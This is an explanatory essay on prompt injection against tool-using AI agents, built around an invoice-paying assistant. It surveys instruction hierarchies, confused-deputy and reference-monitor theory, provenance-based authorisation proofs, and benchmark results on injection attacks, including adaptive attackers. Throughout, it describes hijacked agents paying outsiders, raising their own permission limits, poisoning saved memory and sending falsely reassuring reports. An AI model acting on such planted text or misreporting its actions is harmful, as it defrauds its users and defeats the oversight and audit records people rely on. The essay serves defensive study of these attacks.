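# Prompt injection as a threat to an AI agent's permissions and records

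## What prompt injection is, and what an agent's permissions and records are

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants. A language model takes in text and produces more text. An attacker with no authority over the assistant puts an instruction into the text the model takes in, which doesn't require a password. The attack succeeds if the model follows that instruction.

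In a plain chatbot, prompt injection usually results in an odd or embarrassing answer. It can do more harm in an *agent*, a language model that is connected to tools and chooses actions in a loop until it gives a final reply. An agent can send email, edit files or pay bills, and while it works it reads text by many people who have no authority to instruct it.

The term *prompt injection* first appeared in a Twitter post in May 2022 and caught on that September. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which text submitted for translation made OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon the translation. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, independently proposed the term, naming it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Five months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks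 by someone who never talks to the model but plants instructions in material it is likely to retrieve.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker writes the user's message, from indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive in a web page, an email, a document or a tool's output. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. A user who injects instructions directly is usually working against the company that built the application, whereas indirect injection can turn an agent against an honest user who made an ordinary request.

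### The agent loop

Suppose a company lets an AI purchasing assistant pay supplier invoices of up to 5,000 euros without asking anyone. An employee asks it to deal with the new invoices, and it opens an email from a supplier with an invoice for 4,200 euros. The email also contains text in which an outsider asks for payment to a different account.

A purchasing assistant would get from the request to the payment by running a loop much like the one that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model first assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step. In Codex, this includes standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may do, some facts about the computer it is working on and, last, the user's request. The software converts the context into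 tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates new tokens in response.

Those new tokens are either a final reply or a *tool call*, a request for the software to carry out an action. For example, the model writes a request to open a mailbox because it cannot open one itself. The software opens the mailbox, appends the result to the context, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final reply to the user, which Bolin notes could take hundreds of tool calls.

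For the purchasing assistant, the first call might list the new mail and the second might open the supplier's message, which brings the outsider's text into the context. The third call could be the payment, without anyone having typed anything between the calls.

The software adds to the context and seldom removes anything. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the system reuse earlier computation. The supplier's email therefore stays in the context at every later step, including when the model writes its reply to the employee. It is still there when the model handles the employee's next request, unless the software has condensed the conversation because it grew too long.

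Bolin also points out that the final message ends the agent's turn but is only part of what the agent produced. With Codex, the main output is often the code it changed on someone's machine. A payment and the message reporting it are likewise separate outputs, and the basic loop does not compare them.

### Why the model might obey an email

Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a form that expects, say, a name, and careless software pastes it into its own command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine never executes the data. In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model with the same separation, with one slot for instructions and others for the material to work on. OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for the two, but instructions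 in the data field could still take it over. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

This is because a language model works out a likely continuation from everything that precedes it, including both the employee's instruction and the outsider's line. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

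Developers label each message in the context with a role, and AI companies train their models to rank the roles. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the order OpenAI uses: system messages from the model's provider come first, then the application's developer, then the user, then tool results. The set of acceptable responses starts as every response the model could give, and each role's instructions narrow it in that order. Instructions that would leave no acceptable response are ignored. In symbols, if $C_i$ is the set of responses that role $i$ permits and $B_i$ is the set still acceptable after role $i$, then $B_i = B_{i-1} \cap C_i$ if that intersection is not empty, and otherwise $B_i = B_{i-1}$.

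This settles conflicts, but the purchasing example may not contain one. The employee asked the assistant to deal with the invoices and said nothing about account numbers, so text that supplies an account number contradicts no higher-ranked instruction. Guo and colleagues class tool results as untrusted, but their formula discards only what conflicts with something ranked above it, so a model could apply the formula perfectly and still pay the outsider.

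The ranking leaves out whether the author of a text had any authority over the matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, study this gap with simulated shoppers whose assistants read text controlled by a seller. The seller gains no permissions, sees no private data and changes no facts about the products, yet can steer the assistant towards its own offer. They argue that being allowed to publish a product description doesn't give anyone the right to direct a customer's agent.

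Even where instructions do conflict, training makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not stop all of them. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept writing new conflicting messages. People then attacked the trained model, adapting their attempts as they went. Robustness, the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction, rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, a large gain that still leaves roughly one failure in eight. Despite these remaining failures, the trained model reached the ceiling on OpenAI's fixed set of injection tests for agents, which is a good reason not to read too much into results on fixed sets.

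*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for the remaining failures. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to identify each passage's label from the model's internal activity. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening in a small open model from OpenAI. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored an average of 85% as "the model's reasoning" when the labels were correct, 83% without labels, and 85% when the labels assigned the whole conversation to the user. The labels hardly affected how the model classified the text, because it relied on style. The paper reports the same pattern for other roles and other models, including for text that sounds like a user's but is labelled as a tool result.

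So the ranking is a tendency, whereas a security boundary has to block a forbidden action every time, however persuasive the request. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI is more hopeful about the long run. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the newer attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people, and predicts that a maximally intelligent model will resist such manipulation better than a human would. That may well be right, but companies do not rely on their human staff's resistance either. OpenAI gives the example of a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get them, so a separate system caps the amount.

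### Where an agent's permissions are

The purchasing assistant's power to pay comes from several sources. One is a *credential*, a digital key that the bank or payment system accepts as proof that a request comes from the company's assistant. NIST, the US standards institute, is looking mainly to existing standards for agents' credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. One of these standards is OAuth, which people already use to give one program limited access to their account in another.

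Another is the *tool list*, the set of actions the software offers the model. An assistant without a payment tool can read about payments but can't make them. There are also the *approval settings*, which determine whether a call runs at once, waits for a person or fails. Course slides from UT Austin describe a permission system in terms of what the agent can access and when it must ask, and emphasize that the limits on access should hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

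*Authorisation* is deciding whether a given person or program may take a given action at a given moment. An *enforcement point* is the software that every action must pass through and that can refuse any action. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Instructions in the context therefore affect what the model attempts, but not what the surrounding software allows.

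The two are easy to confuse because permissions often appear in the context as well. Codex gives the model a written description of its sandbox, the restricted part of the computer in which its commands run, and guidance on when to ask the user. The description helps the model plan, but the sandbox is enforced outside the context. In Codex, it covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and Bolin notes that tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits.

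The 5,000-euro limit could be just a sentence in the assistant's instructions, in which case the model may follow the outsider's text instead. It could also be a check that the payment system runs on every amount, which would block larger payments whatever an email says.

Approval settings are also stored as data. When a user of Claude Code grants lasting approval for a command, the software usually writes it to a settings file in the project, and the approval applies to future sessions there. Anything that can edit such a file can change what the agent may do in later sessions, so it matters whether the agent's own tools have access to it.

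### Three kinds of record

When the assistant finishes, the employee reads its final reply, typically something like "I have paid the invoice." This is the *self-report*, the agent's own account of what it did. The model generates it like any other text, with the supplier's email still in the context, and the employee relies on it, often without looking at anything else.

*Agent memory* is the set of notes an agent saves and rereads in later sessions. The model writes them, other software stores them, and the agent is their main reader. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the system automatically adds an instruction to check the saved notes before doing anything else. This helps with long projects, but it can also carry the effects of an injection into later sessions. Suppose the purchasing assistant saves the outsider's account number as the supplier's new bank details. Next month it would find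 that number among its own notes, without the suspicious email it came from. Greshake and colleagues pointed to this kind of persistence in 2023. An injected note can now reach more agents, since Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lets several agents share one store, though a company can make a shared store read-only.

The application, not the model, saves the note, so it can inspect the text or refuse the model's request.

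An *audit log* is a record of actions that others can later use to establish what happened. Ideally, the software that carries out an action writes the entry as it acts. Security staff and accountants rely on the log, as does anyone who suspects that an agent's self-report is wrong. Anthropic's managed agents have a memory and a log of changes to it, which shows the agent and session each note came from. According to Biometric Update, NIST aims to trace an action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who delegated the permission. In a single consultation, NIST (2026) asked for public comment on controls against prompt injection, auditing, and *non-repudiation*, which means having evidence strong enough that a party cannot later deny an action.

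David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He adds that failed calls deserve attention because an attacker will probably need several tries.

Who writes a record matters more than what the file is called. If the purchasing assistant uses a tool to write log entries about its own payments, the log is a second self-report, even though the auditor expects it to be independent evidence.

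### Four things that can go wrong

The assistant first sends 4,200 euros to the outsider's account. Its credential is valid, the payment tool is on its list of permitted tools, and the amount is under the limit, so each of those checks passes. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy* because someone without its legitimate authority has led it to use that authority.

The agent's reply to the employee can then be false or incomplete. If the agent tells her only that the invoice is paid, and not that the account number has changed, she has no reason to call the supplier and the bank while there is still time.

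An agent whose tools can change permission settings might also raise its own limit or add the new account to the approved payees. Those changes would stay in place after the agent had processed the email, and later payments to the outsider would look routine.

Suppose the payment system correctly logs that the purchasing assistant, acting for this employee, paid 4,200 euros to this account at 9.14. An investigator still could not tell from the entry that an outsider had supplied the account number. To show that, the log would need *provenance*, a record of who wrote each piece of information that influenced the action. If the assistant wrote the entry itself, the investigator could not be sure even of the account number.

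Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a payment system with its own list of supplier accounts would refuse the transfer, but the employee might still read that the invoice had been paid.

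## The theoretical argument for keeping authorisation outside the model

The term *confused deputy* comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Norm Hardy describes it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records.

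One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler, the original "confused deputy", had permission to write to that file even though the customer did not, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, but no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Banning output to the system directory as a fix would have blocked legitimate requests, and adding a special check for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

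He preferred *capabilities*, tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer hands the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no right to the billing file has no token for it, so the compiler cannot make the mistake.

Capabilities cannot prevent every confused-deputy attack, however. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved this in *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks*, which also gave the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) describes two of the attacks they analysed. In one, the attacker supplies a value that the deputy writes to a protected place. In the other, the attacker controls a condition that determines which protected write the deputy makes. In both, the deputy can be using its own rights on its own files, so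 controlling who may name a file doesn't help.

An outsider's text can supply the account number the purchasing assistant uses, and it can also influence which invoice the assistant pays, or whether it pays at all. Rajani, Garg and Rezk turned to provenance tracking, and their fuller version also tracks influence through conditions. Whenever the program enters a branch, it adds whoever influenced the condition to a running label, then checks that label before each write.

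Someone reading an ordinary program's code can see which condition controls each write, but any text in a language model's context might affect any of the model's choices. The cautious assumption is therefore that everyone whose text the model read influenced everything it did afterwards.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers can repair a compiler like Tymshare's, but he sees no equivalent repair for a language model, and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) likewise treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, not just a machine-learning problem. They recommend checking each tool call against two maps, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the information came from.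 An email inbox appears on both, because the agent needs permission to open it and an attacker may have written the messages in it.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this when a legitimate user might be hostile. The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user is allowed to do.

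The mechanism had to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter the check can switch it off.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

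Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial Honeywell system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended that restriction while most of the operating system ran. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was too large for anyone to verify.

A language model would do worse at authorising actions. Software can consult it before every action, which meets one requirement. But anyone whose text reaches the model's context can influence its decision, and nobody can exhaustively test a model with billions of parameters.

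Another principle from the same decade, *least privilege*, holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and reduces the number of programs to examine afterwards. Tymshare's compiler needed to write one file in the system directory but had permission to write all of them. A purchasing assistant has the same defect if it can pay any bank account when its company has only forty suppliers.

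Least privilege has a limit, though, because the assistant's job is to pay invoices. The company can't take away its permission to make payments, which is the permission the outsider wants to use.

### Two runs with identical text

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, begin by defining an action as *escalating privilege* if at least one person or program that influenced it had no authority to take it. The definition does not mention prompt injection. Formally, let $I(a)$ be the set of people and programs that influenced action $a$, and let $P_t(u,a)$ mean that $u$ may take action $a$ at time $t$. Then $a$ escalates privilege exactly when $P_t(u,a)$ is false for some $u$ in $I(a)$.

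This definition does not depend on whether a text looks malicious. An outsider who steers a payment with a polite and plausible sentence has escalated privilege. The definition does not cover a supplier that abuses authority it already has, so a company needs other controls for that.

Their first proposition is that no deterministic rule can guarantee to stop unauthorised actions if it uses only the user's request and what the model reads or produces. The purchasing assistant example proves this. Suppose the supplier's email gives a new account number. In one run, the supplier's bookkeeper wrote that line, and the company accepts her word on where to pay her firm. In the other, an outsider who has got into the supplier's mail system wrote the same line. The employee's request and the model's context are identical in both runs.

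A rule based only on this material must give the same result both times. If it allows the payment, the outsider gets the money. If it refuses, it blocks a payment the company wanted to make.

Randomising the decision does not help. A rule that allows the payment with probability $q$ errs with probability $q$ in the outsider's run and $1-q$ in the bookkeeper's run, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

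The proof holds whether or not the model is gullible. A model that never disobeyed anyone would face the same choice, because the text does not show who wrote it, and that information has to come from software that recorded the author.

Such software could, however, add the verified author to the model's context. The two runs would then differ, and the model could in principle decide correctly. So the proposition shows where the information must come from, but not whether the model should make the decision. To conclude that it should not, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt must also assume that the model may do anything with what it reads, including ignore the author's name. That is a reasonable possibility to plan for, because in experiments by Ye and colleagues, models classified text by its style and largely disregarded the role labels.

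The identical emails are an extreme case, since forged text usually contains some clue. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. They consider the best possible attempt to tell trusted from untrusted text using the model's internal representation of it. If the two are equally common, the lowest achievable error is

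$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For the two emails TV is 0 and the error is one half, no better than guessing. If TV were 0.98, the error would be 1%.

The error can be very small under the formula. Pant and colleagues also assume, without proving it, that the representations overlap in the deeper layers of a model. They exclude systems in which an external policy engine authorises the tool calls, because those systems do not rely on the model to tell the texts apart.

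*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar limit for filters that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning that it gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it cannot make every output safe. Some prompts lie exactly on the boundary of the safe region, with safe prompts arbitrarily close to them. The filter leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave at least one boundary prompt unchanged. The theorem does not apply to filters that abruptly replace suspicious prompts, because they aren't continuous, or to controls on actions.

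### What the model is still needed for

Conversely, the second proposition in *Conflux* is that software cannot reliably choose the right action from several permitted ones based only on who influenced the action and what each of them may do. Suppose that two invoices are waiting, the company permits payment of either, and the employee has asked to pay the one from the printing firm. Both payments are permitted, so unless something understands the request, the software can only refuse both or pick one blindly.

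Buckley and Schroeder de Witt conclude that a useful system needs both outside software to determine which actions are permissible and a model to choose among them. A system that refused every action would be perfectly secure but would get no work done. They leave open whether every good design separates these roles so cleanly.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, let a model write the list of permitted steps, but show it only the user's request and the list of tools. The model has not read any emails at that point, so an injected instruction cannot affect the list. This works well for specific requests. The design does not cover a request to do whatever an email says, and "Deal with the new invoices" comes close to that. It also does not cover an attack on the source the user meant to rely on, such as a false account number in an invoice email.

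### Intersecting everyone's permissions

The rule at the centre of *Conflux* is that an action may go ahead only if every person who influenced it has permission to take it. If $X$ is the set of those people, the permitted actions are

$$\mathrm{Permitted}(X) = \{\,a : P(u,a)\ \text{for every}\ u \in X\,\},$$

which is the intersection of their individual permissions. The permissions come from the access-control system that the organisation already has.

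Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from a report that Ben wrote. The agent can do so only if both Ava and Ben have permission to update that record. If Ava asks for a calendar event and the agent has read a document by an outsider, the software blocks the request without checking whether the document contains an attack, because the outsider doesn't have permission to create events in Ava's calendar.

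David C repeats a version of this idea from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that reads a party's text is reduced to that party's privileges. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt trace their own rule to a military integrity model from the 1970s, in which a program that reads less trustworthy data is then trusted less itself. Their version keeps track of who each party is, so an outsider with no rights over payments might still be allowed to book a meeting.

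Adding a person to $X$ can remove permitted actions but never add any, so the order in which an agent reads things matters. An assistant that opens the day's new mail before paying an approved invoice may lose the right to pay, but it can do both if it pays first. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore propose planning the order of reading, or having the agent read risky material in a separate branch. Neither approach helps when a single action depends on the untrusted text.

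Paying a new invoice is such an action. The amount comes from the supplier's email, so the supplier has influenced the payment. The rule therefore blocks honest invoices along with fraudulent ones, unless the company has recorded that the supplier may trigger payment of its own invoices.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that a system following this rule never carries out an action that escalates privilege if five assumptions hold. Every action of the relevant kind must pass through the check. The provenance records must include everyone whose input influenced the action. The list of those people must not be empty or contain an unknown author. The software must apply the rule correctly. It must also carry out the same action it checked, and the permissions used in the check must still be current.

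The proof goes through a run one event at a time. When the agent reads a document, the software adds the document's authors to the list and removes nobody. The model's output adds no authority. When the agent proposes an action, the software confirms that everyone on the list may take it. By assumption, the list includes everyone who influenced the action, so they all had permission to take it.

*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It proves that confused deputies cannot occur if every relevant effect passes through a check and the system attributes each effect to the request that caused it. It also points out that even when a system tightly controls which components can start a new chain of authority, a request can still trigger one of them. For example, an incoming email might trigger a scheduled payment job that runs in the company's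 own name, and the record would then omit the email's author.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt regard accurate provenance as the assumption most open to challenge, and the purchasing example shows why. The outsider's text arrived inside an email from the supplier. If the software records one author per email, it lists only the supplier, who is permitted to cause this payment, and the payment goes through. The same thing happens when a trusted employee copies an attacker's paragraph into a new document and the system lists only the employee.

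An attacker can control an agent even when every message it receives names the correct author. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a gateway that delivers messages. The attacker forwards a genuine message from one trusted person and withholds a conflicting message from another, which determines what the agent does even though every author on record is honest. At the purchasing company, the attacker could be someone who deletes the supplier's email cancelling an invoice.

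A cautious system could list everyone who might have written something, at the price of refusing legitimate work. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of drawing up the list in 351 constructed scenarios, with no language model involved:

| Whose permissions the software checks | Average number of people | Safe tasks wrongly refused | Vulnerable cases let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 1.00 | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
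| Everyone who might have contributed | 8.62 | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who actually contributed | 3.08 | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

In a symbolic model, the cautious list has a false denial rate of about 17%, which better records reduce to zero. The live agents in the paper's runs only read data, so those runs do not show whether the design would stop a bad payment or how much ordinary work it would obstruct.

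The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a permitted payment has the right amount or account, and *Conflux* needs a separate check for those. The theorem doesn't cover messages either, so it would not prevent the assistant from sending the outsider a copy of the supplier's contract.

### From actions to records

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove their results for actions. The same reasoning seems to apply to records, but that inference needs one extra premise.

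Suppose the assistant pays the supplier in one run and the outsider in another, and replies "I have paid the invoice" both times. An employee who reads only the reply cannot tell who was paid. Asking the assistant to include the account number might not help, since a hijacked model could give the supplier's number.

The argument also assumes that a hijacked run can end with the same text as a normal one, in which case the text can't show whether the run was hijacked. Nothing in the agent loop prevents this, though how often it happens has to be measured by experiment. The same problem affects any log entry or memory note whose wording the model chooses. *Notarized Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent's trace of its own actions, because the code that produces the trace is the same code that may be misbehaving.

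The bank's record distinguishes these two runs because the money went to different accounts. In the earlier case, where the bookkeeper and the outsider write the identical line, the payment goes to the same account in both runs and the bank's entries match. Only provenance can separate those runs, so *Conflux* attributes actions using the provenance and permission records and gives no weight to the model's explanation.

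Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for auditors in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Under an explicit model of what the records contain, an audit can support a claim about all of an agent's actions only if it has a record that the agent does not write. They illustrate their method with an invented company that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one such email in the chat window, and the mail gateway confirms that it was delivered. But the company's policy requires approval from a separate authorisation server, and that server's log shows none for this email. If the log is complete, this email disproves the claim. For another email, the server's log is missing, so the auditor cannot reach a verdict.

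### Models that seldom fail

A company might accept all of these proofs and still doubt that they matter in practice, because they show what could happen in the worst case without showing how often it would happen. Businesses tolerate some fraud and human error, and a model that fell for one attack in a thousand might do better than the staff it replaced.

A low failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker is trying to cause the failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, an attacker who sends a thousand emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists one wording may also resist similar ones. But attackers learn from what fails, and sending another email takes almost no effort. One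 success may be enough if it triggers a bank transfer that nobody can reverse.

The rate itself is also hard to establish. Organisations used to employ "tiger teams" to break into their own systems, and Anderson argued, too strictly, that when such a team fails, the only safe conclusion is that the system's security is unknown. Repeated failures by skilled attackers are some evidence of strength, but only against those attackers and the methods they tried. In a recent example, Guo and colleagues' model reached the maximum score on a fixed set of injection tests, but people who adapted their attempts still got past it.

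A better version of the objection is that the comparison is uneven, because the theorem in *Conflux* assumes the worst about the model and the best about the provenance records. If both can fail, the outside check might let through more bad payments than a well-trained model would, and no proof rules that out.

The usual argument is that people can inspect a small piece of software in ways they cannot inspect a language model. This is convincing for code that compares a list of names with a table of permissions, but less so for provenance, which depends on mail servers, document stores and every program that copies text between them.

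The theoretical case is therefore stronger for some controls outside the model than for others. A payment limit of 5,000 euros, or a fixed list of supplier accounts, works without anyone knowing who wrote which line of an email. A rule that depends on tracing every author can fail whenever the tracing is wrong. With a fixed list, the company must still decide when a supplier's account has really changed, but an employee can check by calling the supplier on a number the company already has.

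## Experiments on what agents do after reading injected text

Proofs about hijacked agents don't establish how often hijacking happens, so researchers measure it by attacking agents in simulated offices, banks and websites. A typical test case gives the agent an ordinary task from a user, such as paying a bill. The researchers plant a different instruction, such as to send money to another account, in the material the agent will read. Software simulates the mailbox and the bank, runs the agent's tool calls and records what they change. A short program then checks whether the unwanted transfer went through in the simulated bank.

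AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is a well-known early example of this design. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks in total. It pairs each user task with every attacker goal for the same environment. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, which makes 144 pairs, and the four environments together have 629. For each pair, one check tests whether the agent completed the user's task and another tests whether it achieved the attacker's goal. An agent can do both, for example by paying the user's bill and then paying the attacker.

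### What counts as a success

The *attack success rate* is the share of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal under a study's rules, and it depends heavily on those rules. A study may allow one attempt or two hundred, and it may test the model alone or the product with all its filters on. Anthropic selects its browser tests so that the agent always encounters the planted text, which excludes real attacks that fail because the agent never opens the page.

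The program scores the attack by checking the bank balance, so the agent's reply doesn't affect the score. If the purchasing assistant pays the outsider but reports that it paid the supplier, the attack still counts as a success.

However, the program can only look for actions that its developers thought to forbid. The sellers in Wang and colleagues' study wanted the assistant to promote their product, which it could do without making an improper tool call, so the study counted how often the customer chose that product. GPT-5 was the assistant and six models took turns as the customer, in 144 combinations of task, customer profile and difficulty. The seller's product was stronger than its rivals in a third of cases, comparable in a third and weaker in a third.

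The seller's instructions raised the share of customers who chose the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three agent systems, compared with neutral product text. A check for forbidden actions would have detected none of this. The size of the effect is uncertain because real shoppers may be harder to persuade than simulated ones, but an agent can clearly pass an AgentDojo-style test and still act on behalf of someone other than its user.

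### Results from 2026

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents with prompt injections. It worked with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers to turn the attacks into a benchmark. After removing duplicates, Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that had worked against many models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attackers' goals include leaking private data, destroying files and moving money.

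Anthropic published results from this benchmark in September 2026, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. (A system card is a company's report on how it tested a model.) The figures give the probability that an attacker has succeeded at least once after a certain number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
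| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from any other company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's remaining failures were mostly in operating a computer through its screen, where the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with zero in tool use.

The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection, but with its general filters for dangerous cyber and biology content, which send a request to an older model when they trigger. Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not have had safeguards. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model work better against it. That seems fair, but it means Anthropic chose which comparisons to publish. Fable 5.1 is no longer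 the latest version, since Anthropic announced its successor on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In figures OpenAI published on October 7, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026). About one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with about one indirect attack in 35. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same imbalance in an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI also calls its larger GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers shouldn't be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's, because each company used different attacks.

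The security company PromptArmor has tested models from several providers on long office jobs, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The company says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a claim it has a commercial reason to advertise. If the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resists every attack in the other known benchmarks but is still vulnerable.

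### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks becomes a less useful test over time, because developers can train against it and attackers switch to new methods. Nasr and colleagues reported in *The attacker moves second* (October 2025) that defences tested on fixed attacks did worse against attackers who adapt. Anthropic cites that work in its September card and warns that static tests can give "a false sense of security".

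Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves by trial and error. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against older Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later built a stronger Shade by training it for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's injection probes added. These inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction.

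| Model, with step-by-step reasoning on | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

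The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios because the attacker, Shade, got better. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier version of Shade but much less safe against the stronger one. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and a low rate may just mean that the attacker was weak.

The 9.26% in Fable 5.1's row is largely a score for an older model, Opus 4.8. In that test, which used the earlier Shade, Anthropic's cyber filter triggered so often that Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the answers. With the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was against it. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of the attacks in them worked.

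The 2,826 may not be a fair sample, because the filter removes requests that look like hacking, and a promising attack on a coding agent probably looks like hacking more often than a weak one does. The result would be remarkable if the sample were fair. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep these filters on, so the test cannot show whether Fable 5.1 is very robust or faced mostly weaker attempts.

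Anthropic calls the conditions "deliberately permissive". Shade practised on the scenarios it was later tested in, but a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and hundreds of failed attempts might attract attention. This is a reasonable objection to reading 90.93% as a forecast, though it applies less to popular products with standard settings, because an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it.

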